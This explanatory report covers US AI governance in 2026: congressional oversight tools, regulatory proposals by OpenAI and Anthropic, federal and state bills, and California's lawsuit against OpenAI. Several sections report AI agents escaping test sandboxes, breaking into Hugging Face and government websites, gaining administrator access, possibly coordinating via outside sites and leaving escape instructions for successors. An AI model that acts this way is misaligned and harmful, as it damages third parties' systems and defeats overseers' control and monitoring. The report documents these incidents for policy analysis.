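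Five minutes of questioning is often too little for this, but senators can follow up in writing. Four senators, including Kennedy, sent Altman written questions after the 2023 hearing. Senators can define their terms in a written question, and a witness who answers weeks later with a lawyer's help cannot easily say that he misheard or was joking. A committee can also ask the witness to answer under oath.

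The false-statement law is easier to apply if the committee says in writing that it is conducting an investigation and describes the subject. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for information on OpenAI's policies against conflicts of interest. A knowingly false reply could fall under that law if the committee is conducting a review under its own rules.

A committee can subpoena a witness to appear or a company to hand over records. Documents are most useful before the hearing, because senators can then base their questions on them. A person who defies a valid subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department again decides whether to bring the case. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a company.

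It generally cannot use that court procedure against executive branch officials acting in their official role. This could matter for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department approves Nvidia's exports. The Banking Committee voted to subpoena him if he failed to appear on 17 December. The Associated Press called that session public, while KIOS said it would be closed. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, said Lutnick could probably wait until the new Congress convened in January.

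### Making an officer sign

Congress could also require executives to certify facts regularly, so that senators would not have to wait for a hearing to get those facts on the record. It did this for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom in which senior executives claimed not to have known what was in the books.

Under the act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign a statement with each quarterly and annual report, certifying that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they have set up controls to ensure important information reaches them, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does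 not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is willful.

The part about controls makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because the executive has already signed a statement that he built a system to keep himself informed. At many companies, executives therefore ask the managers below them to sign similar statements first, which creates a record of who knew what.

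A version for AI could require an officer of Harrow, the hypothetical developer, to certify every quarter that the company ran each test its safety framework calls for, and to list any it skipped. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, whereas SB 53 puts the duty to comply on the company. Investors had feared that SB 1047 could send people to prison for a mistaken prediction. A certificate limited to past facts would avoid that risk, because an officer can find out whether a test took place.

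Requiring executives to certify their companies' financial reports does not guarantee convictions. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's certification rules. Several of his finance chiefs admitted to the fraud, and some testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

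Signing could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since an officer can safely certify compliance with a vague framework.

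## July to December 2026: agent incidents, investigations and renewed calls for regulation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer by itself. Over the summer and autumn, agents from OpenAI and other developers, including Anthropic, also reached other outside systems, among them government websites.

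Legislators had mostly argued about harm that models might do one day. After the incidents, they could ask what had happened, when a company's managers had learned of it, and whether the managers had told the public everything.

### Letters and inquiries

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters from House Democrats. In the first, the signatories asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat.

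The other two letters went to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026), they contained 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI.

Democrats were in the minority, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. A Democrat on a committee could propose one, but the Republican majority could vote it down. Johnson favoured a "light touch" and had described a June meeting with Altman as very productive. In November, after the letters, Democrats still had the companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their list of subjects to investigate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

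Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September with seven questions, some in several parts, and a deadline of 24 September. By then METR and another research organisation, Redwood, had published reports on the Hugging Face attack, and other researchers had found signs of the agents' activity elsewhere. Blumenthal could therefore be more specific. Among other things, he asked for:

- a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation;
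- the reason METR and Redwood had received data for only a limited period, and whether OpenAI had refused them anything;
- the date when OpenAI learned that its agents might be using outside websites to coordinate, and its reason for not disclosing this;
- an explanation of why it had released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor;
- any recommendations from the board's Safety and Security Committee that the company had rejected or not carried out.

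An investigator could check most of the answers against OpenAI's records. If the company gave a date, for instance, an internal message about the websites from before that date would contradict it. But Blumenthal was in the minority and wrote as an individual senator, so he could not enforce the deadline, and the false-statement law would probably not have covered a false reply.

Blumenthal used the letter to promote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill he had introduced with Hawley in 2025 that would require independent audits. Axios reported that Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach the same week. Hawley's party controlled the Senate's committees, so he had a better chance than Blumenthal of obtaining a hearing or a subpoena.

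Chief executives Altman and Amodei did not attend an Australian inquiry, and Kwon appeared for OpenAI. An Australian summons generally has no force against someone in California, so such an inquiry depends on the company being willing to send a witness. Kwon was a senior witness, since he had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 and answered the senators' questions about its computing pledge.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

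On the day Blumenthal sent his letter, OpenAI published a request for mandatory national regulation and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane, by then the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what he wanted:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
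- stronger cybersecurity requirements;
- clear rules for reporting incidents, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment;
- mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before a model's deployment.

Eighteen months earlier, Lehane had proposed a federal partnership that he called "purely voluntary", and in June 2026 Altman was still asking Congress to fund government testing and reject pre-release approvals. The September request was therefore a large change in OpenAI's policy position, though not necessarily a return to licensing. If the developer runs a required evaluation and judges the result itself, it does not need anyone's permission, and Altman could support the rule without contradicting what he said in June. If an official has to agree that the model passed, the rule is a form of pre-approval.

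The requested written notice would fill the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. A duty to report whenever a model gets around security controls would have applied to the attack whether or not anyone was hurt.

OpenAI also changed its approach to the states. In 2025 it had asked the Trump administration to preempt state rules on frontier models, but now it backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and protections for children who use chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI described its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline that Congress can later write into federal law. Congress could still preempt state rules under this approach by adopting the baseline and preventing states from adding to it.

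### Anthropic asks for a power to block models

Anthropic's position had moved further by the summer. In a June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In 2024, the company had asked California to remove most of the provisions in SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. The power to block a model would let a government intervene earlier than almost anything in that bill would have allowed.

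To explain the change, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee serious dangers but could not tell exactly how they would appear or how best to test for them. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot predict a technology's effects until it is too established to control easily. He argued that legislation written too early risked imposing pointless work without making anyone safer.

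That explanation fits the argument Anthropic made at the time in its letters on SB 1047. It does not fully answer the company's earlier objection that inexperienced officials might enforce the wrong precautions. An agency that can stop a model's release has to make a harder judgement than an attorney general who sues over a poor safety protocol.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. His September essay of the same name had proposed a broader plan of outside evaluation, coordination between governments and industry, and talks with China. The new proposals were more specific:

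1. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build later ones.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

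The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models that then do the same. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Suppose a developer finishes training a powerful model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, it could study the model and test its safeguards immediately, but could not use it to help develop a successor until 30 April. This would give staff time to notice if the model was deceiving them.

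Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. After training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones, except in safety work. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

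Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to require. Critics could fairly ask why it does not wait 60 days now. Amodei would presumably cite competition. He called even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped its promise to pause alone. The November proposal is consistent with that decision, since a law would make Anthropic's competitors wait too.

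He still opposes a general halt. In the essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His fifth principle would let the government stop a particular model, but only until its developer improved the safeguards.

### Altman and Brockman propose a limit on superintelligence

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

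The two men had sounded less willing to stop in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that preventing anyone from creating superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require a global surveillance regime. In 2026 OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The 2023 post also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, so the change is smaller than it looks. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the new position did not come naturally to him.

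OpenAI proposed to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The model assigns a probability to each word in a passage, based on the words before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

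This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it early and cheaply, without designing a separate test for every skill. But it has weaknesses as a legal standard. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its private code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

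The larger difference between the essays concerns who would enforce the limits.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | Developers agree on shared standards | Congress sets them by law |
| Who checks? | Independent assessors under the September request; nobody named in the November essay | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside the company |
| When may a developer go further? | When it shows adequate safeguards at each capability threshold | When safety has kept pace with capability, and after a wait before using a model to build its successor |
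| What about state laws? | States build a baseline that Congress can codify | Federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed |

OpenAI's November essay gave governments no specific role, although the company had asked Congress for mandatory rules in September. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants Congress to handle testing and reporting while developers decide how far superintelligence should go. But an agreement without an inspector would have the same weakness as the Seoul pledge. Diario TI notes that the essay left open where the first limit would lie and what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

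In a 2025 op-ed, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted by Weinberg in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*). Yet the draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with congressional offices would have displaced most of SB 53's main duties. The minimum standard in Amodei's essay would leave stricter state laws in place, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the new federal rules.

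Casar thought both companies' ideas were too weak. He replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. On the right, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

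### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump responded to the September calls for a slower pace by saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he invited technology executives to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed.

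The Los Angeles Times put its length at 308 words. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises four layers of controls:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
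3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord goes further in some respects than the commitments the companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. It covers training, which would have been relevant to agents that escape before a model's release, and it gives directors named duties. It is weaker in other respects. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, pointed out that the 2023 commitments had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The accord's four layers also lack anything like the Seoul promise to hold back a model if its risks stay too high.

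*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explained that the accord created no new legal requirements, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty under the document. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards themselves. Harrow could therefore sign, select an auditor, agree with the auditor on what to examine, and decide whether its own controls were "robust".

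Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that evaluators hired by a company are vulnerable to pressure. Financial auditors face the same problem because their clients pay them, but legislators have added licensing, inspections and penalties for bad audits. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

Even so, signing it may have some legal effect. A company that tells the public an independent auditor has examined its controls is making a factual claim, which could be a deceptive practice if false. The FTC, which was already investigating several AI companies, could demand the audit contract. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might also apply.

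The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei welcomed the accord in November as a beginning, but argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

### The bills in Congress

The companies' calls for regulation did not produce agreement on a bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that in mid-September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself.

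The companies' positions in this dispute are better evidence of their preferences than their essays are. OpenAI publicly asked for mandatory tests but backed negotiations that critics expected to produce something weaker. It might have judged that a modest bipartisan law was the most a Republican Senate would pass. Anthropic could wait for a stronger bill, but if none passed, its opposition would have helped leave the country without federal rules.

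Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) gave it a mixed review and argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had started with a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In the same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

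Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes the disputed clause, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A court might have to decide whether "new" includes obligations that states have already passed into law, such as the Illinois audit duty, which does not begin until 2028.

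On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would override another state's 30-day one. If the federal law required evaluators inside each company and a state required annual audits instead, somebody would have to decide which protected the public more, and that would be harder than comparing deadlines.

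Trahan's new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to Politico, as cited in the roundup by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The administration continued to oppose state rules without waiting for Congress. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53 and added child protection plans for popular chatbots. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

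In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". Colorado had by then replaced its law with a narrower one.

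### California's new laws on outside evaluators

While Congress negotiated, California began to set up the outside checks it had left out of SB 53. SB 813 covers organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 covers the register of AI auditors. These are the first two subjects on OpenAI's September list of California bills.

A developer that promises an "independent" audit under the White House accord can define independence for itself. AB 1405 gives customers and officials a public standard to compare that definition with. If Harrow hired a firm that failed the standard, Harrow would have more trouble defending its claim that the audit was independent.

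A register does not oblige anyone to hire an auditor, and SB 53 leaves outside evaluation optional. The two laws therefore matter most if California adopts Newsom's November proposal for compulsory testing or if Congress requires audits. Creating the system first also makes practical sense, because an audit requirement that starts before there are enough competent auditors would either delay releases or encourage superficial work.

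### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Many were worried about data centres in particular, so the poll does not show which AI policy they wanted.

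The change matters most for investigations. Democrats will chair the committees from January and could subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for answers to the questions that House members sent them in August. Markey joked that there would be a great many subpoenas.

Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats' reported total, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than their reported total. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that there might be a "chilly response from the White House".

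Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it because they would lose control of the subject. Anthropic's stricter principles, Trahan's floor and the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would lead to very different laws.

Some Republicans are interested in legislation. Nathaniel Moran of Texas helps lead the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to write bills and respond quickly to incidents. A limited law on incident reporting looks more achievable than a power to block models, because Republicans have supported similar reporting requirements in the states and OpenAI and Anthropic both want them. States may still act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments.

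### The charge that regulation protects incumbents

David Sacks made the best-known accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when he was advising Trump on AI. He said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture is when an industry influences rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve its own interests. For example, a large developer might accept an expensive requirement because its smaller rivals would find it harder to meet.

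Amodei answered that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. This is a good reply with respect to the laws that have passed. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model does not have a frontier developer's duties under SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would not regulate it either. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations probably spends tens of millions of dollars on computing, so the cost of writing reports is small by comparison.

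Amodei's November essay drew similar complaints. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that if rules apply only to developers with large legal departments, those developers will write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch AI off, despite saying much about aligning AI itself.

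His argument is stronger against licensed testing than against the disclosure laws. If only a few licensed organisations can test a frontier model, a newcomer may have to queue while an established developer already has evaluators in its offices. Officials who can block a model may also be more cautious with a company they don't know. The choice of measure could also favour an incumbent. OpenAI, for example, would have an advantage if regulators based their thresholds on its method of calculating perplexity.

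The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for the leaders. It would apply to a developer that had just trained a much more capable model, and a rival two months behind could use the time to catch up. If several leading developers had to wait at once, their order might not change, but companies further back would still gain on them. Anthropic has already accepted some of this disadvantage by delaying its own model while Google, according to Freedom Bunker, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

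OpenAI and Anthropic's support for export controls serves their commercial interests, because the controls would hold back Chinese competitors. The companies back three bills that would track Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there for 18 months. These measures may also be good security policy, and Amodei argues that a longer American lead would give developers time to be careful. Legislators have to assess that claim separately from the benefit to Anthropic.

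Industry groups also raise the cost to small companies when they ask for federal preemption. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that inconsistent state rules could drive small services out of some states. But Keith reports that Schruers's example of a conflict came from online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the data they can use to do it. Such conflicts are a real difficulty for small websites, but they are not an argument against state laws that apply only to a handful of frontier developers.

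Legislators can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by keeping thresholds high enough to exempt newcomers, funding testers who do not depend on the companies' fees, setting deadlines for official decisions and letting a developer appeal if an agency blocks its model. A start-up that later reached the frontier would then have to meet the same safety standard as OpenAI or Anthropic, but neither company would control when the start-up was tested.

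## November 2026: California sues OpenAI over its safety statements

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled the public about how carefully it tests its models, and that its tests put other people's computer systems at risk. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

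The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also lists 100 unnamed defendants, whom the state can identify later. The complaint relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Civil Code allows the state to act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

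### What California alleges

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also allegedly said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments strong enough to stop a model from doing damage outside. California says these statements misled customers and the public.

The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. This is some of the state's better evidence, because anyone keeping constant watch should have noticed hundreds of agents attacking another company for about two and a half days. OpenAI could reply that it was monitoring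 the experiment but the monitoring failed. Much would then depend on whether it had promised to watch its agents or to stop them.

The complaint also says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of these policies is the Preparedness Framework, which the state alleges called for continuous, robust monitoring that OpenAI never put in place. If so, OpenAI broke a published commitment. Breaking an unpublished policy has a different legal effect, because the policy cannot have misled customers who never saw it but could show that OpenAI knew which precautions it needed.

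California also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while training and testing them. OpenAI can reasonably answer that testing the worst a model can do requires switching off the refusals that would hide its abilities. But a model without those refusals needs a stronger sandbox, and the state says OpenAI's sandbox was "flawed and exploitable".

The complaint describes other incidents involving code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In one incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

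Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. This is the most specific charge of concealment. Not all of the 80 cases are confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK notes, and some may have been trivial. The gap would be deceptive if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete, or if the undisclosed incidents contradicted its assurances about control. A full list would help settle this, but California says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

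### The dispute over the subpoena

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, less than seven weeks before he sued. The complaint says the company "failed to substantially comply". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the response as little more than already public material, "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI evidently supplied something more, since the figure of 80 came from the company, but the two sides disagree about the details behind that figure.

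Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but a lawsuit gives him wider powers, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial. In California a lawyer can usually question a witness for up to seven hours and ask about the company's own records, while a senator at a hearing often has five minutes. A witness who knowingly lied about a material point could be prosecuted for perjury under state law.

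### The orders California wants

The state asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the allegedly unlawful practices. This would require the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. A 2023 California law allows the attorney general to seek such profits in UCL cases, while private plaintiffs can generally recover only what a company took from them.

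A court may find it hard to write a workable order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable data security, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely could fail for the same reason. A more specific order might forbid live internet access during certain tests or require staff to review alerts within an hour. Such rules are easier to enforce but may become outdated when a later model can escape the test environment by another route.

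In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so OpenAI could lose the case even if it wins the argument about its statements. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

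OpenAI could answer that lead paint was still poisoning children in thousands of homes, while the Hugging Face attack lasted days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and did not affect other customer-facing models or data. The state therefore has to rely heavily on the risk of future attacks and use the other incidents as evidence of that risk.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards across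 OpenAI's research systems, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Other developers have also lost control of agents, but this is a weak legal defence. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958) that an enforcer may generally act against one company before its competitors. The defence might even help the state, because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. OpenAI's repairs could matter more, because a judge may see less need for an order if the company has already fixed its sandbox. However, repairs made after July do not show that its earlier statements were true.

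OpenAI has so far responded through its spokesman. Defendants in California have 30 days after service to file a response, so OpenAI's first filing was not due before mid-December. On 22 November Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### The three branches of the Unfair Competition Law

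Bonta's office had warned developers in January 2025 that it would apply the UCL and other long-standing laws to AI, according to MLex, a legal news service. A practice violates the UCL if it falls under any one of the law's three branches.

A practice is *unlawful* under the UCL if it breaks some other law, which the UCL "borrows". IBTimes UK reports that California accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The state's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, is an obvious law to borrow, but it applies only to people who act knowingly. OpenAI could argue that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing. The state would then have to show that someone did know, or persuade the court that the company was responsible for what its agents did.

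A practice can be *unfair* even if it is legal under every other statute. California courts have used several tests for unfairness. A common one weighs the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the conduct and the company's reasons for it. OpenAI would argue that testing dangerous abilities protects the public. California would agree that the tests are useful but say that OpenAI could have run them in a properly sealed environment.

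*Fraudulent* has an unusually wide meaning in the UCL, covering any statement likely to deceive reasonable members of the public. The attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed the statement, or that anyone lost money. Even a true statement can violate the law if it leaves a misleading impression.

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, writes on its website that its staff watch every experiment around the clock, but nobody works at weekends. To prove promissory fraud, a plaintiff would need evidence that Harrow never meant to keep its word, but the web page and the staff rota might be enough to prove a violation of the UCL.

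A judge will decide whether OpenAI violated the law, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties under the UCL.

### What the penalties could add up to

The state has asked for the maximum penalty, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A judge can set a lower amount after considering how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the company can afford. The total depends mainly on how the court counts violations. The following illustrative sums assume the maximum penalty against both named defendants.

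| What counts as a violation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 misleading statements | 10 × 2 × $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Each of 80 incidents | 80 × 2 × $2,500 | $400,000 |
| Each of 100,000 customers who read one misleading statement | 100,000 × 2 × $2,500 | $500 million |

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so one violation could cost OpenAI more than 80 UCL violations would. California would have to prove 200 UCL violations against both defendants to reach $1 million. But if the court counted each customer as a separate UCL violation, the UCL total could far exceed that, since SB 53 has no provision for counting a false statement to many readers as more than one violation.

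Courts have imposed large penalties before by counting individual communications. In 2020 a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He counted more than 270,000 violations and charged $1,250 for each. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company said in its conversations with doctors. Johnson & Johnson's communications promoted a medical device to the people who would choose it. California would need to show how many people saw OpenAI's safety statements, and a blog post about research may have had few customers among its readers.

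### Why California did not sue under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the public nuisance law. The complaint requests penalties under the UCL and brings no claim under SB 53, though the state could use SB 53 indirectly by treating a breach of it as an unlawful practice under the UCL. According to AFP's account in TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking state law through inadequate safety procedures, disregard for public safety, unsupervised testing of a dangerous product, and misleading statements.

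SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its published framework, so it might seem the obvious law to use. But several features of it probably made the UCL more attractive:

- SB 53 provides a civil penalty but no express power to order a company to change its testing, which is the main thing Bonta wants.
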